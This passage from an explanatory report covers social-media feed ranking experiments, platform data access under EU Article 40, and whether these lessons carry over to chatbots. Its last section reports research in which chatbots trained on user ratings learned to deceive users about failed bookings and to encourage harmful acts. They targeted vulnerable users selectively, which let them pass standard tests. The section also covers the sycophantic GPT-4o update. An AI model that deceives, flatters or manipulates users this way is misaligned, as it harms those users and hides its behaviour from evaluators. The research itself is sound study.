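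| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while scrolling, 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* equates the two points with about three years of change in American attitudes. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

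It is odd that a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. The extra posts came from the participant's own political side, and such posts may have a stronger effect. Both estimates are also imprecise, so the true effects could easily differ in size. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted. The change in anger had disappeared by then.

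Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect would be small, but their figures don't support much confidence in that conclusion. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. The rate was more than a third lower, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

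The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Jonathan Stray led from CHAI, compared five alternative rankings on three platforms at the same time. Stray had more than 40 co-authors, including Milli, Hadfield-Menell, and Andrew Guess, who had worked on the 2020 election experiments. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, helped run the challenge.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a competition. Teams submitted 21 ideas for rankers, and judges chose eight finalists. Three of these designs went into the experiment, and the organizers added two more that used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit. The five rankers worked as follows:

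- *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by the average of six scores from Jigsaw's software: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same average but subtracted points for things like insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of a feed, mainly with posts that a language model judged ideologically surprising, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
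- *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The first two rankers can order the same posts differently. Suppose a woman writes a moving post about losing her job and ends it by calling the other party's voters idiots. Her post averages 0.5 on the six good qualities and a dry explanation of a tax rule averages 0.3, so *Uprank Bridging* puts her post first. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* might subtract 0.2 for stereotyping and outrage and 0.3 for the insult, which would lower her score to 0 and put the tax explanation first.

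Bridging usually means favouring content that people on opposed sides both value, and *Diverse Approval* comes closest to this. It gave each post a score from 1 to 5 for each party and used the lower one. A post that scored 5 with Republicans and 2 with Democrats would therefore rank below one that scored 3 with both. Platforms can use the behaviour of real people instead of a language model's predictions. Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on X, favours notes that users who normally disagree both rate as helpful. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a non-profit platform called Sparkable ranks posts in a similar way. The Challenge had no such data, and the team didn't systematically check the model's predictions.

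The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 on Facebook, X and Reddit. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the rankers or to a control group of 2,729, whose feeds they did not change. They surveyed people at the start, in the week before the election and in the week before the January inauguration, and compared how much each group had changed.

### Results of the Challenge

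The table gives changes relative to the control group. The polarization measure combines the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. The experience index is based on questions about whether people had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, had negative experiences or seen things they thought were bad for the world. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

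| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
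| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

The rankers together reduced polarization slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties, which averaged 40 points, fell by about 1.5 points. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

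Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party, while the Challenge also measured warmth toward people's own party. In the Challenge, people became a little warmer toward the other side and a little cooler toward their own, in almost equal amounts, and neither change was significant by itself. So about half of the improvement in polarization may come from people liking their own party less.

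*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* looks like the best of the five rankers. It reduced polarization about as much as *Add News* did, without a significant decline in users' experience. The two rankers that users liked least both inserted posts from accounts they didn't follow. *Diverse Approval*, the purest form of bridging, had the smallest estimated effect on polarization and reduced users' time on X by half a minute a day. But the experiment was too small to rank the five reliably, and future work may well reverse their order.

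### How firm the results are

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. The team had hoped for as many as 12,000. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the losses probably didn't cause the effect. The people who remained may still differ from ordinary users. The team screened over 250,000 people to find its sample, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned that way.

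The treatment was also shorter and weaker than "six months" suggests. The two rankers built on Jigsaw's software started in early September, but the other three started in October, and on Facebook they started only on 21 October. People in those three groups had seen changed Facebook feeds for at most about two weeks when they answered the pre-election survey. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

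The experiment tested ten outcomes. If they were independent and none had really changed, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005, which the decline in users' experience meets (about 0.002) but the fall in polarization does not (about 0.02). This correction may be too harsh, because the team built four of the five rankers specifically to reduce polarization, and all five estimates are in the same direction. Even so, the evidence that the rankers made people's experience worse is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization. Taken alone, the estimated 1.5-point fall in polarization is compatible with anything from a three-point fall to no change.

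The effect on polarization was also smaller, and no longer significant, when the team left out everyone who had used X before the experiment. This removed almost half the data, so the effect may have been there but too small to detect. Changing X's feed may also have caused most of the overall effect.

The figures for time spent may not describe all five rankers. Stray and colleagues' results for the five together are almost identical, to the third decimal place, to those for the two Jigsaw rankers combined, which is surprising because *Diverse Approval* had the opposite effect on X. A simple average of the five gives a rise of about 0.13 minutes on X instead of the reported 0.32, and falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

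Stray and colleagues argue that the trial reduced polarization without necessarily conflicting with platforms' business model. Their main evidence is that use rose on X. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev's *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the team's preregistered plan, lists total time across all three platforms as a main measure of use. By that measure, people spent about 11 seconds less per day, a 2% drop that was not quite statistically significant. Each company also cares about its own platform. Participants spent nearly 7% less time on Facebook on their computers, and Facebook's managers had rejected changes over losses they would probably consider smaller.

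Jigsaw partly funded the two rankers that use its software, and its staff are among the authors. One of the two was among the most successful, so there is reason to want an independent test. However, the other did not have a significant effect, and *Add News*, which doesn't use Jigsaw's software, did about as well as the successful one.

### What companies have found

Companies have run many more experiments of this kind than researchers have, but published few of them. Cunningham and colleagues, including Stray and Milli, wrote up the evidence from the day-long session that Stray and others held with staff from seven platforms. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back more than a chronological feed does, and evidence that adding other signals can increase this effect.

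The benefit can take a long time to appear. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed several measures of quality from the feed ranking of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. Companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short could have led a company to reject YouTube's change and approve the Facebook feed that eventually reduced activity.

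Five of the seven platforms were already predicting users' answers to surveys about individual posts. One platform reported a weak correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, but weak predictions can still help across billions of posts. When Facebook used predicted survey answers to rank political content in a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12%. The Knight-Georgetown Institute nevertheless describes surveys as far from pervasive among platforms in general.

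Companies can also pick survey questions to get the answers they want. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers support demoting something controversial. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A company learns little about what users value from a survey used this way.

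Much of this evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents or from unpublished results that participants described, so outsiders can't check it, but it fits the Challenge's results well. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and every polarization estimate in the Challenge is below that. Narrower aims are easier to achieve. For example, a platform can reduce how often strangers contact teenagers much more easily than it can make those teenagers happier.

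### Small effects at platform scale

A shift of 0.027 standard deviations would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th, a change too small to notice in a friend. But a few people might have changed more than the average, as might also be the case for well-being.

Stray and colleagues point out that a fall of 1.5 points undoes about two and a half years of growth in the American gap. The arithmetic is correct, but the trial measured a single drop. If a platform adopted one of the rankers and nothing else changed, the gap would fall by 1.5 points, then grow back to its old level in about two and a half years. It would still be smaller than it would have been without the new ranker.

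Other ways of reducing polarization have larger effects at first. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which interventions such as short conversations narrowed the gap by 5.4 points on average, but there are serious doubts that such effects last or can reach many people. A platform can apply a ranking to everyone and keep it running. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The trial lasted long enough to make a novelty effect unlikely, but it provides no evidence of compounding.

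The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts these rankers for everyone, because politicians and journalists would adapt, the change would also reach phones, and less polarized people would share less polarizing posts. Facebook's experience with MSI supports the first reason, since publishers and parties did change what they wrote.

That experience also suggests one way the plan could fail. BuzzFeed and the Polish party were adapting to a score that Facebook had introduced to improve well-being. If X started rewarding compassion and personal stories, marketing firms would soon learn to put them in every post. The Challenge didn't face this problem, because nobody outside it was writing for its rankers. But it did provide a hint of how easy gaming might be. Jigsaw's software included a score for nuance, and the team had to drop it because it mostly rewarded long comments.

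A company that adopted one of these rankers would also be steering its users' political feelings, which Lazar thinks requires democratic authorization. Users could instead choose such a feed themselves. Several members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source tools that would let people on Bluesky and related apps pick or create prosocial feeds. GreenEarth could show whether people keep using these feeds when nobody pays them to. It would be a poor test of the larger effects the team expects, since people who choose a bridging feed are probably already less hostile, and politicians have little reason to write for a few thousand users.

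## Access to platform data

Researchers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed feeds from outside the platforms, in volunteers' browsers. Many questions about feeds are hard to answer from outside because the companies hold most of the evidence.

### What each question requires

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a feed favours insults. She can collect public posts and find that 100 of a day's 1,000 political posts, or 10%, are insulting. But if each insult got 5,000 views and every other post got 1,000, insults made up 36% of what people saw. To find this out, she needs a log of what the platform showed. View totals wouldn't tell her how many people saw the insults, because 500,000 views could mean that 500,000 people each saw one insult or that 5,000 people each saw all 100.

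To learn why the insults did so well, she needs the ranking scores, including those of posts the platform considered but left out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a guide to running feed experiments, that a company can publish its ranking code and still withhold the models that produce the scores. Outsiders also rarely get the full pool of candidate posts.

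To find out whether the ranking caused the difference or people simply like insults, a researcher would have to change the ranking for randomly chosen users. She also can't learn from a platform's records whether the insults did any harm. Stravato Emes (2026) argues in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that even a complete record would show what the system did but not how it affected people.

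| Question | What it requires | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| What did people see? | A log of the posts shown to each user | The platform |
| Why did they see it? | Ranking scores, including those of rejected posts | The platform |
| Did the ranking cause it? | The power to change the ranking for random users | The platform, or researchers with volunteers |
| Did it affect their lives? | Surveys, or records of things like votes and health | Mostly people outside the platform |

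To check whether a feed gives Black musicians less exposure, fairness researchers also need to know which musicians are Black. A platform may never have recorded this, and EU privacy law gives data about race special protection.

### How access shaped the research

Milli and colleagues had access to Twitter's internal data when they built their model of how much users value content, which can't be observed directly. Carroll and colleagues had no platform logs and tested their penalty for shifting users' preferences only on simulated users. The 2020 election experiments changed real users' feeds, but only with Meta's permission. Critics later disputed one of the results because Facebook had changed its algorithm during the experiment.

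Other researchers picked questions they could answer without a platform's permission. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to use a setting that X already offers. Wang and Singhal studied Bluesky. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that Bluesky gives researchers an open interface, while TikTok makes them apply for access. Bluesky is far smaller than Instagram or TikTok, so the platforms easiest to study may be a poor guide to the ones most people use.

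### Access opened and closed

Until recently, outsiders got whatever data the companies chose to give them. Facebook's best-known data-sharing scheme began in April 2018, when it agreed to share data with researchers through a new body called Social Science One. Shortly before, news had broken that an academic's app had collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook didn't release the main dataset, which covered the web links people had shared, until February 2020, and it added random noise to the data to protect users' privacy.

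In September 2021 Facebook told the researchers that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't determine. People with clear leanings probably see more politics than others, so studies based on the data may have overstated how much political news the average American saw. The researchers had no way to check the data against Facebook's own records.

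A month earlier, Facebook had disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University, including Laura Edelson. They ran a browser extension that collected the political advertisements shown to volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting privacy and following an order from the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator. An official at the commission replied that the order didn't prevent this kind of research.

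Twitter used to give academics free data, but stopped in 2023 after Elon Musk bought the company. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and offered a replacement that most journalists couldn't use. CrowdTangle had shown how many people reacted to a post but not how many saw it.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

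The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to provide access to their data. The European Commission decides which platforms qualify, and it added Reddit in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). The Act therefore now covers all three platforms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

Article 40 has one route for data that anyone can see on the platform and another for data that only the company can see:

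| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, comments, like counts | What each user was shown, data used to personalize feeds, results of A/B tests |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is based |
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without a university | Vetted researchers at a research organization |
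| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision |
| Open since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Under both routes, the research must help people understand the "systemic risks" that the act requires platforms to assess each year, such as harm to elections. Researchers must disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need. Vetted researchers must also publish their results free of charge.

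The second route had to wait for detailed rules, which the European Commission adopted in July 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' "content exposure and engagement histories". Carroll and colleagues' method needs almost exactly this data, so a vetted team could in principle train the model on data from real people for the first time. The list also includes records of how a company changed its moderation systems.

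Platforms can object to a request for non-public data only on limited grounds. According to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a company has 15 days to say that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The Commission's rules add that commercial considerations don't justify an automatic refusal, though they may justify stricter conditions.

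Article 40 lets researchers request a company's data, but it doesn't let them run experiments on the platform or make the company run them. If a company has already tested a ranking designed to reduce harm, a researcher can ask for the results. A company that doesn't want to know the results can avoid having any to share by not running the test.

### How requests have fared

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's findings. For five months after the duty to provide access took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time. It often asked applicants for more information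 on one point and then rejected them on another.

X also argued that researchers must study risks in the EU "directly and exclusively". Under that rule, a team comparing false claims about elections in France and Brazil might get no data. The Commission rejected this reading, as the German news site netzpolitik.org explains in *Digital Services Act*. The site also reports that the Commission counts more than two months as undue delay and lets eligible researchers collect public pages automatically without asking first.

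In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok, like X, had failed to give adequate access to public data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Companies can respond to preliminary findings or offer binding commitments before the Commission makes a final decision. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that platforms still refuse requests by arguing that the research isn't exclusively about EU risks, an argument the Commission rejected in X's case.

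Researchers can also go to court. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International free access to public data for a study of the Hungarian elections. In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who come from the organizations that brought the case, write that as far as they know, this is the first time a court has recognized such a right. The court also ruled that researchers can sue where they are based instead of in Ireland, where X has its European headquarters and lawsuits are expensive. Other German courts don't have to follow the ruling. The group had lost an earlier case over data on the German elections because it waited too long to sue.

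Even researchers who get access may not get the right data. Companies usually supply public data through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. Stravato Emes cites studies in which research APIs left out about 50% of the posts shown on Instagram's Explore feed and 25% of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. The APIs also covered English-speaking male creators better than others. A fairness researcher who used them to measure exposure could wrongly conclude that a feed rarely shows certain creators, when their posts are only missing from the API data.

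The route for researchers to get non-public data has barely started. Applications opened on 29 October 2025, and the first decisions were expected in late February 2026, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025). Most large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator decides most cases. It published guidance in February 2026. According to a later note by the law firm Matheson, *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, the regulator had not yet used its power to demand data for researchers and had reportedly rejected one application.

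The timetable is slow even without the delays that are natural in a new system. If the regulator takes all 80 working days and the company then objects, researchers could wait about 20 weeks, or longer with mediation. A researcher studying how a feed treats an election would have to apply roughly five months before she needs the data, and the company may have changed its algorithm by then.

### The United States

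The United States has no law like Article 40. Senators first proposed one, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, in 2021, but Congress hasn't passed it. Some American politicians now oppose the European law too. In January 2026 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's reasoning in the X case and presented it as proof of censorship. Marsh and Seiling reply that the decision concerned posts that anyone could already see on X.

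American researchers can use the European law in some cases. X rejected applicants from outside the EU, but the Commission found that Article 40 restricts the subject of research on public data, not where the researcher lives. A professor in Ohio could therefore apply to study false claims about elections in Europe, or perhaps in Europe and the United States together, but she would probably have no right to data for a study of American elections alone. So Article 40 would have done little for the teams that experimented on feeds during the 2024 US campaign, which used browser extensions.

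### How a browser extension changes a feed

A browser extension is a small program that a user adds to a web browser. It can change a page before the user sees it, as an advertisement blocker does. In the Challenge, the extension worked like this:

1. A volunteer opened Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and the site sent her browser a batch of posts.
2. The extension intercepted the posts before the page displayed them and sent their text to the researchers' server.
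3. The server scored the posts with one of the five rankers, put them in a new order, and in some cases removed posts or added others.
4. The extension passed the new list to the page, which displayed it as an ordinary feed.

The extension also recorded which posts appeared on the screen and what volunteers did with them. Over six months, Stray and colleagues logged 196 million items that people saw. Researchers can also use an extension to randomize volunteers' feeds and use surveys to measure the effects on their attitudes, but an extension can't provide the platform's ranking scores.

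The delay was a serious problem because people might leave a slow site whatever it showed them. Stray and colleagues therefore sent the control group's posts through the same server, which returned them unchanged, and delayed every group by the same 500 milliseconds. Total loading time was one to two seconds on most platforms. The extension increased the delay gradually over each person's first two weeks, before it reordered any posts, so that people wouldn't notice a sudden change.

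Facebook supplied posts in groups of five, which made reranking the feed harder. Waiting for 50 posts would have taken too long, so the extension fetched ten and then another 35 in the background. Once the first ten were on the screen, it couldn't move a better post up from the second batch. It also left advertisements and uncaptioned photos and videos in place.

### Limits of the method

An extension can reorder only the posts the platform sends it. X's 2023 code considered roughly 1,500 posts for each request, so an extension that receives only the top 50, about 3% of them, cannot move up a thoughtful post ranked 400th. Piccardi and colleagues therefore consider it easier to push posts down than to move good ones up. Researchers can insert posts from elsewhere, as three of the Challenge's rankers did, but they have to find suitable ones and make sure the like and share buttons work.

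The method also misses most phone use. The Challenge accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. If such a person did the other 70% in phone apps, the ranker could change less than a third of what she saw.

People must agree to take part in browser extension studies, so the results may not apply to those who would refuse. Extensions also can't show how politicians or publishers would adapt to a new ranking, and Piccardi and colleagues say they can't be used for experiments on whole networks.

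The software can also fail. At first, one of the Challenge's rankers worked only for people who visited X through x.com, not twitter.com. Another fault made the counts of posts viewed on Facebook unreliable before September 2024, and the team had to drop one of the measures it had promised to report.

Some researchers ask people to donate their data instead of altering their feeds. EU privacy law lets users request the data a platform holds about them, which they can pass on to researchers. Stravato Emes notes that the files are often incomplete. TikTok's files contain links to the videos a person watched but not the videos themselves, so a researcher may find that many of the links no longer work.

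### The cost of testing a ranker

When CHAI announced the Challenge in January 2024, Stray and colleagues estimated that recruiting and paying enough people to test one ranker would cost about $50,000. At 1,500 participants per ranker, that is about $33 each, and testing five rankers would cost $250,000. The estimate did not include software. In their paper, the team thanks eleven engineers and lists eight funders.

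For that money, the team expected an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The rankers' effects on polarization turned out to be less than half that size. The number of participants needed rises with the square of the precision, so detecting an effect of 0.03 the same way would take about eleven times as many people, at more than $550,000 per ranker. The Challenge needed fewer because it compared people's answers with their own earlier answers, which removes much of the random variation. But a university team still can't afford to test twenty ideas this way.

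A platform can test a ranking on a million users without recruiting or paying them, include their phone use, and choose from every candidate post. Most of the difficulty of a browser-extension experiment therefore comes from working without the platform's help.

### Reasons for refusing access

Privacy is the companies' best reason for refusing to share data. A log of everything a woman's feed showed her for six months could reveal that she is pregnant or looking for another job. Removing her name may not protect her, because she may be the only person whose feed includes a particular small town's council, a local choir and a support group for a rare disease. The companies can also point to Cambridge Analytica, which got its data through an academic.

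The European rules deal with much of this. The regulator can require researchers to analyse data in a secure system without taking copies, and it can end their access if they no longer meet the conditions. These protections are stronger than those in the Cambridge Analytica case, but they still depend on researchers and regulators doing their jobs, and each additional person with access adds a chance of a leak.

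Privacy is a much weaker argument for refusing to share public data. X rejected researchers from outside the EU on data protection grounds, yet it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month or more. Any danger to users from sharing those posts with researchers would also have come from selling them.

Companies also worry that spammers would exploit details of the ranking system. This is a fair reason not to publish everything, but a weaker one for refusing access to a few vetted researchers who have promised to keep the data secure. X published its ranking weights in August 2026, so it apparently considered the risk acceptable.

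The requirement to request only necessary data protects users but can also hinder researchers. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on coordinated propaganda, cites the concern that outsiders may not know enough about a company's data to specify what they need. The rules require companies to publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues don't have to be complete, so researchers may not know to request something like a "good for the world" score.

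Browser extensions raise their own privacy problem. The Challenge's volunteers agreed to take part, but its server also processed posts in their feeds by friends who had not. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that entrants' rankers could not call outside services, for privacy and security reasons, which reduces the risk. Facebook could reasonably object to the processing of friends' posts, but its objection would be stronger if it offered researchers a safer way to run the same experiment.

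## Whether the findings carry over to chatbots

Vendrov and Nixon's main argument for working on feeds was that the lessons would help with more capable AI systems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best available test of that claim. A chatbot runs on a language model, which first learns to predict text and is then rewarded for good answers in further training. Companies have mostly relied on paid raters to say which answers are good, but they are increasingly interested in using their customers' reactions, which cost nothing to collect. A chatbot that learns from these reactions has an objective much like a feed's.

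### Training on users' ratings

Micah Carroll, who had studied preference shifts in feeds, helped to find out what such training does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small language model that already had safety training and trained it over several rounds on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. Other language models played the users, in four settings:

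- Therapy: a user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes answers that support the idea.
- Booking: a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, for example, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and dislikes hearing about it.
- Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead enjoy it, and then rate the chatbot more highly.
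- Politics: a user asks a question that gives away their opinion, and likes agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from another family behaved similarly.

Not everyone who asks about drugs would reward a chatbot for encouraging them, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only a few users who could be swayed. Even when such users made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged only them. It gave everyone else appropriate advice.

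Ratings reward a chatbot for telling users apart and giving each group the answers it likes. Suppose 1,000 people ask about drugs, and 20 give a thumbs up only to encouragement, while the other 980 give one only to good advice. A chatbot that encourages everyone gets 20 thumbs up, one that gives everyone good advice gets 980, and one that can tell the two groups apart gets 1,000. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation similarly identified a user's politics first and then chose posts to suit.

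Targeting also makes the harm harder to detect. The chatbot trained on users of whom 2% were swayable scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxicity as it did before training. These tests use general questions, so they rarely contain the cues that trigger the bad behaviour.

To reduce the harm, Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely helped in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a company might have concluded that it had fixed the problem. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in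 such weather.

The experiment shares the main weakness of the feed simulations, which is that the designers decided how users would react. They could reply that the result needs only a small minority of real people to reward bad answers, which is easy to believe. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, but training became too unstable to show more harm. So the experiment mostly tests one-step manipulation and provides little evidence about whether a chatbot would plan to change someone over months.

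### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A real case followed within months, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day, a process that took about a day.

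ChatGPT's training combines many reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed memory and included newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The arithmetic resembles a feed's ranking formula. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a quarter of the main signal's weight, the honest answer wins by 0.925 to 0.825. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

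OpenAI had evidence of the problem before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process, and users in its A/B tests liked the new version. OpenAI went with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees say in it that people in the A/B tests were also more likely to come back to the flattering version every day.

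OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But if people returned more often to the flattering version, a company that measured satisfaction by return visits would also have chosen it.

The error lasted only days, whereas Facebook kept its emphasis on comments and reshares for years. One reason may be that flattery from a chatbot is easy to see. When a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, and anyone could judge the answer. A person looking at a feed full of angry posts can't tell whether the ranking or her friends made it that way.

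However, the quick withdrawal removed only the worst version. OpenAI went back to its March update, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, the default from August 2025, was less validating, and that some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People may return because the answers are good, so return visits are hard to interpret.

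### Approval, retention and sales

There is now good experimental evidence that people like flattery that harms their judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. Those who talked to the flattering one were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. These are stated intentions after one conversation, so they don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered or whether people kept using the chatbot for months.

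Approval and harm sometimes go together in real conversations too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. Some users, for example, asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and sent them almost unchanged. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline.

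Anthropic's usual safeguard, a model trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, didn't reliably help either, because it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. Sharma and colleagues allow that people may want to defer to a chatbot, in which case the thumbs up would be sincere. The researchers measured the potential for harm and mostly couldn't see what users did afterwards.

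Some companies openly optimize chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators compared answers by how engaging they were, and other models predicted signals such as whether the user would reply within ten minutes. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new versions raised engagement. The best raised the share of days on which people used the characters by 8.8%, and another raised the amount of use among active users by 19.4%.

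Version 12 went wrong in a way that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict. Meta's scoring model rated its answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, well above the usual range, yet use among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a score above 65% as a warning. But its target was engagement, so this change protects Meta's measure of success without ensuring that the chatbot serves users' own interests.

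The closest match to a feed comes from Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) predict how likely a user is to agree, complain, gain an insight or come back within some number of days, among other outcomes. They combine these probabilities into a weighted sum, as a feed's ranker does, using weights they chose by hand.

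Tests on simulated users showed that the weights matter. Rewarding agreement alone produced 95% of the predicted retention gain from rewarding all 26 signals. But it also led users to write shorter messages and mention distress less often, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as users opening up less. Rewarding only long messages led users to express more distress and apparently encouraged them to dwell on it. Rewarding all 26 signals avoided most of these effects.

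Slingshot then ran a three-week trial of a chatbot trained on the full set, with about 6,700 real users and a control group of similar size. The share of people who came back a week later rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more insight and more positive feelings. These results are encouraging and suggest that several carefully chosen signals are better than one. But this was the developer's own study, and it didn't measure whether people's depression improved.

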